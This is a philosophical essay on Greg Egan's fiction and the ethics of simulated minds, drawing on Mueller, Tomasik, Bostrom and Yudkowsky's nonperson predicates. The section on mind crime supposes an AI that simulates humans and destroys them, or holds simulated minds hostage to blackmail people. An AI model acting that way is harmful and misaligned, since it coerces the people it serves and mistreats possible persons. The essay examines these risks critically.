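Tegmark cites *Permutation City* for the narrow point that the speed at which a computer runs a simulation has no effect on how fast time seems to pass inside it. He also cites a paper of his own for this point, so the citation is poor evidence that the novel shaped his theory that every mathematical structure physically exists. He argues that a computer would only need to store a universe's history, not calculate it, and that a complete description of our universe might fit on a memory stick. He thinks it would be absurd if the stick's existence made any difference to whether that universe was real.

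The most serious recent treatment, *Algorithmic Idealism* (Mueller, 2026), also mentions the novel. It proposes that you are a "self state", an abstract pattern containing everything that is true of you at a given moment, rather than an object in a world. The probabilities of what happens to you next depend only on that pattern, and are those that an ideal prediction method favouring simple explanations would assign. Mueller has proved for a simplified model that such observers will tend to find themselves in what looks like an external world with simple laws, a result that pure dust theory can't provide. The model is still incomplete because its self states can only grow, so it can't account for forgetting.

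Mueller notes "amusing parallels" between Egan's theory and his own view that shutting down a sealed simulation doesn't kill anybody inside. He opens with a dying patient who has paid a company to scan and simulate him. By the end he suspects the patient may have wasted his money, since the simulated world exists mathematically whatever the company does. Durham's clients could have said the same about the money they paid for Elysium.

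### If every experience exists anyway

Moravec concludes that if simulations only display worlds that already exist, someone who simulates people writhing in pain is not necessarily more wicked than a novelist who writes unhappy characters. He still sees reasons for restraint, but they concern harm to us. Cruelty may warp those who watch it, and tortured minds might escape into our networks and take revenge.

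Mueller instead distinguishes closed simulations, which no information enters from outside, from those in which programmers keep intervening. His earlier paper *Law without law* (2017) imagines testing a painful medical procedure on an emulated guinea pig called Alice. The ethics depend on how likely she is, from her own point of view, to suffer next. In a closed simulation, that probability is a mathematical fact about the program and is the same whether or not anyone runs it, so running it is like watching a documentary about a war. If the programmers keep intervening, their choices help determine her future, and torturing her is a real "mind crime". Mueller advises people not to talk to their simulations, but to be nice if they do. Durham keeps talking to his Copy, so even this theory doesn't excuse how he treats it.

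Rescue is as problematic as torture. In the 2026 paper, Mueller imagines a woman called Charlie in a sealed simulation, and an outsider who puts a giant pink rabbit wearing a spacesuit next to her house. Charlie probably goes on to experience the simplest continuation of her life, which has no rabbit in it. The woman on the screen who sees the rabbit is a "changeling", equally conscious and with all of Charlie's memories. If that is right, someone who broke into a closed simulation to stop Charlie's torture would probably save a changeling and leave Charlie where she was. Charlie couldn't count on a bale-out option either. Moravec thinks consciousness always continues in some world, and he can't guess what the next one would be like.

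None of this would justify running the torture. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024), which discusses the same framework, warns against inferring that ending a simulation is harmless because the person inside may continue elsewhere. Any such conclusion needs further premises about consciousness, welfare and identity. Also, if you think there is a one in ten chance that Mueller is right, simulating the torture of a million people still has a nine in ten chance of being about as bad as it looks. The theory could excuse the torture only for someone who was almost certain the theory was true, and nobody should be that certain.

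Egan also thinks it matters which minds are run. His regret about evolving intelligent life in the Autoverse makes sense only if running a mind adds something to the world. When readers ask why his characters bother to do anything if the same events must happen regardless, he replies that some people would become passive and others wouldn't, and that he chose the more interesting story.

### Whether running a mind adds anything

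One answer is that running a mind gives its experiences more measure. Leuenberger (2014) develops this idea in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, without discussing Egan. He weights a mind by the programs that could produce it, with shorter programs counting more. Each program generates the universe and then extracts the mind from it. Extracting a mind from a working brain should take a fairly short program. Extracting one from a rock takes a program that includes a giant table matching the rock's states to the mind's, so the minds in rocks have practically no weight and we can stop worrying about them.

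Unfortunately, the same formula discounts minds we ought to worry about. If minds are just twenty bits harder to extract from one kind of computer than from another, they get about a millionth of the weight. Leuenberger accepts this, and writes that engineers could deliberately run synthetic minds on hardware with an extremely low weight, which "would allow us to exploit them fully". He still wants synthetic minds to have appropriate rights until somebody has done the calculation. But an owner could then make cruelty to a mind acceptable by encrypting the mind. Egan's disguised encoding would be enough, and Egan thinks it arguably obvious that the disguise makes no difference to the Copy. Even if we can use measure to predict which experiences to expect, it doesn't follow that we can use it to decide whose pain to ignore.

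Another answer is to count runs. *Replication Ethics* (2017) describes a test case in which isolated computers run identical emulated lives, down to the outcome of every random event. Nick Bostrom had argued in *Quantity of Experience* (2006) that two brains in identical states have two experiences, not one. If they had only one, then in a universe big enough to contain every possible brain state, hurting people would never add any pain. His view seems right, but it has odd results. Engineers sometimes run a critical program on three processors at once, so that two can outvote a faulty third. A Copy run that way would have three headaches when a Copy on one processor would have one. Bostrom also thinks there can be fractions of an experience, so the third processor might add only part of a headache if it were partly independent of the others.

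If the universe is enormous but finite, counting runs still shows why it matters which minds are run, because each extra headache adds to the total. Under the pure dust theory, every headache already occurs infinitely many times, so one more leaves the total unchanged. Anyone who accepts that theory therefore needs some kind of measure instead of a count, and must deal with the problems that measures bring.

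Brian Tomasik goes furthest in the other direction. In an essay on his site Reducing Suffering, which doesn't discuss Egan, he quotes Putnam's theorem, embraces it, and suggests that even simple physical systems may have a little morally relevant mental life. On this view, two electrons that repel each other are, very crudely, avoiding something. The observable universe contains about 10^80 hydrogen atoms, so if each had 10^−70 as much sentience as a person, together they would matter about as much as ten billion people. He suggests giving only a quarter of his resources to the most speculative problems, including this one, and the rest to animals, insects and future digital minds.

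Tomasik's "little" is important because if we allowed every mapping and counted them all equally, each rock would contain every possible mind, blissful and tortured, and nothing we did to the rock would make any difference. By giving simple systems only a trace of sentience, he leaves room for some physical processes to be worse than others. But he can't say which ones are worse, or whether attraction is more pleasant for an electron than repulsion. He replies that a little more thought might favor one answer. Perhaps it would, but Durham's Copy can say exactly what is wrong and what would help.

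## Evolved minds, mind crime and suffering inside simulations

Maria designed the first microbes, and the Lambertians evolved from them. Unlike Durham's Copy, who could at least complain to the man who made him, the creatures that lived and died during that evolution had nobody to complain to.

In the novel, this is mainly a way to get real aliens. Farnell thinks the Lambertians may be stranger than anything we could find in our own galaxy. Maria is uneasy about her "dubious authority" as the mother of a species, but the doubt Farnell reports is about whether the Lambertians will accept the Elysians as their creators.

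Egan did not think carefully about the ethics of evolving intelligent life in a simulation until some years after Permutation City was published. He then decided that anyone who really did it would have to be "utterly morally bankrupt", because evolving intelligence from micro-organisms would involve billions of sentient creatures "living, struggling and dying along the way". He also thought people might soon try to evolve artificial intelligence in their computers. He does not object to using genetic algorithms to breed simple programs for specialised jobs. But he thinks breeding, assessing and killing millions of sentient programs would be an abomination, and that the first AI made that way would have every right to despise its makers.

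Evolving a mind could create millions of sentient programs. Suppose a laboratory breeds 10,000 candidates in each of 1,000 generations, uses the best few as parents for the next generation and deletes the rest. That makes ten million programs. If only those in the last hundred generations are complex enough to feel anything, a million of them are sentient. If each of these spends one day of its own time on tests, together they live through about 2,700 years. If the laboratory needs twenty attempts, both totals are twenty times larger. The programs it deletes near the end are also the most similar to the one it keeps.

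### "Crystal Nights"

A year after publishing this verdict, Egan gave much the same argument to a character in his short story *Crystal Nights* (2008). Daniel Cliff, a billionaire, owns a crystal processor far faster than any other. He wants Julie Dehghani, the AI researcher he most admires, to use it to evolve a conscious machine. She objects that evolution is about failure and death. He tells her that part of her job would be to minimise the suffering, which shocks her more than if he had never thought about it.

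Daniel asks Julie whether she is grateful to exist, despite what her ancestors went through. She is, but she says that nobody inflicted their suffering deliberately and that humans could not have come to exist any other way. Daniel does have another way to create a mind. Julie thinks people can build one with more patience and self-knowledge, and she would rather spend a thousand years getting it right than succeed by his methods in ten. She turns him down and goes back to writing software for robots that play with coloured blocks alongside human infants.

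If she is wrong and evolution is the only method that works, Daniel could say that the choice is between these lives and no lives at all. Egan's own answer doesn't depend on having an alternative. He accepts that our ancestors suffered in the same way, but says that this gives us no right to make anyone else suffer like that. That seems correct, since earthquakes also kill people and nobody thinks this gives us permission to kill.

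The appeal to gratitude is harder to dismiss, because some evolved lives surely are worth living. But the grateful creatures descend from the survivors, and they can't speak for everything that starved. Daniel also plans to select creatures that are happy to be alive and thankful to their creator. Their thanks would then be evidence of how well he had bred them, much as consent in Hanson's economy would be evidence of how well the lenders had chosen.

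Daniel finds another assistant, Lucien, and together they evolve the Phites, crab-like animals in a simulated world called Sapphire. Lucien erases ten million of them in an instant to make room for a few thousand promising ones. Daniel considers this the most painless kind of extinction in history, and he may be right. But the Phites don't develop language, so the two men blight their crops to force them to plan and communicate, and hundreds of millions of tribes starve. Daniel thinks of altering their bodies so that starvation kills them faster, but Lucien points out that this would shorten the period when they are most motivated.

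A kinder engineer using Daniel's method couldn't simply remove the hunger, because it makes the Phites try new things. A breeder who used a different method, scoring programs on harmless puzzles and archiving the low scorers instead of deleting them, might avoid much of Egan's criticism.

Throughout, Daniel tells himself that the Phites' suffering is shallow. Then the translation software reports that they have started talking. He looks down an alphabetical list of their topics, finds a single entry under G, "grief", and says, "No more death." This is the best thing he does in the story, but it comes late, because the Phites had been about as clever as chimpanzees for some time and presumably minded losing their children before they had a word for it.

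Immortality brings the Phites new harms. There is no room for more of them, so Daniel makes them infertile, but couples keep trying to sculpt infants out of material that won't come alive. Some kill themselves. A program that Lucien calls the Thought Police stops their laments from spreading. Daniel reveals himself to a Phite called Primo, who asks why he didn't wait for a better computer or leave the job to his grandchildren. Daniel says he had no choice, as he has told himself at every stage.

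The Lambertians don't believe in their creators. The Phites learn that they have a creator and leave for a pocket universe, taking the crystals with them. The blast from their departure burns sixty per cent of Daniel's body. In hospital he starts planning his own universe with workers in it.

### Minds made by accident

Daniel and Durham both set out to create minds. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considers a machine that creates minds as a by-product of thinking, and calls what it may do to them "mind crime". *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives the example of an AI that simulates humans to learn about their psychology and quickly destroys them. The AI might also simulate minds to use as hostages for blackmail. Or it might run so many simulations of beings in the outside world that those beings could no longer be sure they weren't simulated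 themselves.

An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) ranks mind crime below the other two disasters in Bostrom's chapter, in which the AI pursues a badly specified goal in the real world or turns everything within reach into equipment. A member of the reading group also doubts that mind crime belongs on the list, since humans could carry on as before despite it. That is a fair point if the question is whether humanity survives. But the IEET essay also says that torturing or deleting simulated beings could be as bad as a moral catastrophe in the real world. On that view, the ranking depends more on who the victims are than on how much they suffer.

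Others use the term more loosely. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics What Duties Do We Owe a Sentient Digital Mind* describes a writer called Rourke who applies it to any abuse or exploitation of digital minds, which would include Hanson's enslaved pirate copies.

Yudkowsky's *Nonperson Predicates* had described the accidental version in 2008. People once predicted the planets' positions with cycles and epicycles that looked nothing like the solar system. Their predictions became far more accurate once they could model a simplified Uranus and its neighbours from moment to moment. Similarly, an AI's best model for predicting a man may be a working copy of his thinking. If asked whether it is conscious, the model will say yes for much the same reasons he would, and it could be a person without being the same person as him.

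The possible number of victims frightens Yudkowsky. A machine might test trillions of hypotheses about the humans around it, and some of those hypotheses would be people "who die when they are disproven".

Arbital's *Mindcrime* adds several other ways an AI might create conscious minds. It might simulate alien civilisations in detail because it suspects that one of them is simulating it. It might consider millions of designs for its successor, some of them conscious even if the AI itself isn't. The most efficient program for a routine task, such as allocating memory, might be self-aware, though this case could be milder because such a program might feel neither pleasure nor pain. Even ordinary tasks can involve modelling people, since following the instructions on a toaster oven requires guessing what their writer meant.

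Writers in this debate mostly don't cite Egan. Yudkowsky loved *Permutation City* but doesn't mention it in *Nonperson Predicates*. In reply to the Arbital page's complaint that hardly anyone discusses mind crime, a commenter says that science fiction does, and names *Westworld* and *Black Mirror*. One philosophical paper, *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, does cite Egan on beings who live entirely in simulated worlds, but the work it cites is from 1997, three years after the novel.

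### A test for non-persons

Yudkowsky proposes a safeguard called a nonperson predicate, which tests programs before the AI runs them. It must return 1 for every program that is a person, and may return either 1 or 0 for any other program. A 0 therefore guarantees that the program is not a person, while a 1 means only that it might be. The AI may run only programs that score 0.

This is easier than defining a person, because the test can leave doubtful cases undecided. A test that labeled every program a possible person would be safe, but it would stop the AI from doing anything. A useful test therefore has to establish that some complicated programs are not people, including adequate models of human beings. Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't have such a test.

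Arbital explains why it is so difficult to show that a program isn't conscious. You would need to know a property that every conscious program must have, and nobody has established one. You also can't approve a whole category of programs because they look harmless. Simulations of gravity seem safe, but a large enough arrangement of orbiting bodies could work as a computer, and that computer could run a person.

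The worst difficulty arises because the AI is searching for the most accurate predictor. If the test rules out the obvious models of people, the best predictor left is quite likely to be a person the test misses. A test for recognisable brains, for example, would miss the scrambled version of Durham's Copy that Egan imagined.

Mistakes would have to be extremely rare. If the test wrongly clears one person in a million, and the AI considers a trillion models that are people, it wrongly clears a million of them.

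We can't easily hand the problem to the AI either. To predict what humans would say about consciousness after a thousand years of reflection, it might have to simulate them reflecting for that long. A commenter on the Arbital page objects that this wouldn't be necessary, because an AI with even a crude grasp of Yudkowsky's opinions would know that he would hate being simulated for this purpose. The AI could then ask about doubtful cases or avoid them, the commenter argues. Yudkowsky replies that an AI could read a great deal of his writing and still not know how to apply it to computer programs.

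The objector seems right about the worst cases, since you can avoid kicking dogs without a definition of cruelty. This reasoning helps less with borderline models, which might be most models, and it helps only if the AI cares about the answer. Arbital lists some easier precautions, such as building an AI that doesn't model other minds in any detail, or storing any possible people instead of discarding them.

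### How the harm multiplies

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a far larger scale than any so far, and simulations might cause such suffering. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, is especially worried about animals. A future civilisation might simulate whole ecosystems for science, entertainment or love of nature. Most of the neurons on an Earth-like planet belong to invertebrates, which have short lives and possibly painful deaths, so a faithful simulation of nature would include an enormous number of these deaths.

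He measures the moral weight of an experience by multiplying how sentient the creature is, how intense the feeling is for a creature of that kind, and how long it lasts. If a human's sentience is 1 and a fly's is 0.01, the suffering of a hundred flies counts as much as one person's when it is equally intense for their kind and lasts equally long.

Computers can multiply this further. If a simulated meadow with 10,000 mice were copied onto fifty machines and run a hundred times faster than real time, one year would produce fifty million mouse-years. The intensity might rise too, since programmers could design feelings that no animal has had. Tomasik supposes that 0.01 per cent of future experience might be a hundred million times as intense as ours, which alone would raise the average ten-thousandfold. Nobody knows whether such intensity is possible, and he sets his figures above what he thinks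 most likely because extreme cases dominate an average.

The harm would also be hard to see. People can smell a factory farm and see lorries come and go, but a computer that runs the mice looks the same from outside as one that runs a weather forecast. Some attempts to help could backfire. Removing the animals from a simulated world would make it cost less to run, so its owners might run more simulated worlds.

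Most of Egan's Copies have some accidental protection from prolonged suffering because they run slowly. A Copy running seventeen times slower than real time can experience only about three weeks of misery per calendar year. Elysium removes this limit, and its inhabitants need never die.

Thomas Riemann's Copy keeps reliving the killing that the living Riemann committed, and cuts a mark into his simulated body each time. The body heals, so he cuts again. Farnell reports that Riemann compares his condition to being cast into Hell without a glimpse of Heaven. Nothing can persuade him that he is only the "innocent software child" of a dead man.

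One could argue that Riemann's Copy is innocent. If Durham's consent doesn't bind his Copy, it is hard to see why Riemann's guilt should pass to his. But the Copy remembers committing the crime, and the argument gives him no relief. Peer also cuts himself open, and tears out his heart in front of other people, but he has put barriers in his mind so that the pain doesn't bother him. Riemann's Copy could presumably edit away his guilt in the same way, but he doesn't want to.

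His case therefore differs from typical mind crime, since no programmer is tormenting him. It is closer to a prison sentence for which somebody forgot to set an end date. Farnell quotes a line from Egan's story "Closer", "Anything's bearable—so long as it's finite." Riemann does eventually get out, after a very long time, but his escape depends on the dust theory, which anyone building a real Elysium shouldn't count on.

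### If nobody is at home

All of this assumes that simulated beings can feel. Farnell himself suspects that human thought needs a living body, which software can't supply, but he also takes Riemann's torment as a kind of proof that a Copy can suffer. Egan tells his readers what Riemann feels, but we would have to guess what a real Copy felt.

In *The Interests of Digital Minds*, Bostrom (2018) imagines two pest exterminators about to gas a sealed building. One thinks he heard knocking. The other asks if it could have been the wind and, when his partner isn't certain, tells him to start fumigating. Bostrom's point is that doubt about whether anybody is inside is a reason to check. He suggests borrowing from the rules for animal experiments, under which researchers should replace animals where they can, use fewer of them, and refine their methods so that the animals suffer less. Julie insists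 on replacement when Daniel offers her only refinement.

The comparison works best when precautions are easy. Opening a door takes the exterminators a few minutes, but forbidding an AI to model people accurately might mean giving up a great deal, and nobody has a test for when the ban is unnecessary. Doubt about consciousness is a much poorer excuse for somebody like Daniel, who is spending a fortune to select for it and so can't reasonably plead that it probably isn't there.

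Today's AI developers usually adjust the numerical settings of one large network a little at a time, so that it predicts text better or succeeds at more tasks, rather than breeding populations of rival creatures. Nothing has to starve, and a small adjustment looks more like learning than like death. Reinforcement learning is somewhat closer to Egan's case, because developers run a system through huge numbers of attempts, score them, and make the successful behaviour more likely. Developers also abandon old versions. Whether any of this is bad for the system depends on whether it can be harmed at all, which is an open question.

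Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that if we create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard both to keep them from threatening humanity and to avoid mistreating them. In "Crystal Nights", for example, Daniel uses the Thought Police because he would never trust the Phites without tight control over their culture. If they are conscious, that control is one of the worst things he does to them.

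Training on human writing also removes the evidence that changed Daniel's mind. The Phites had never read any human writing, so when they talked about grief, they had almost certainly got the idea from their own lives. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about grief, so it could talk about grief whether or not it felt any.
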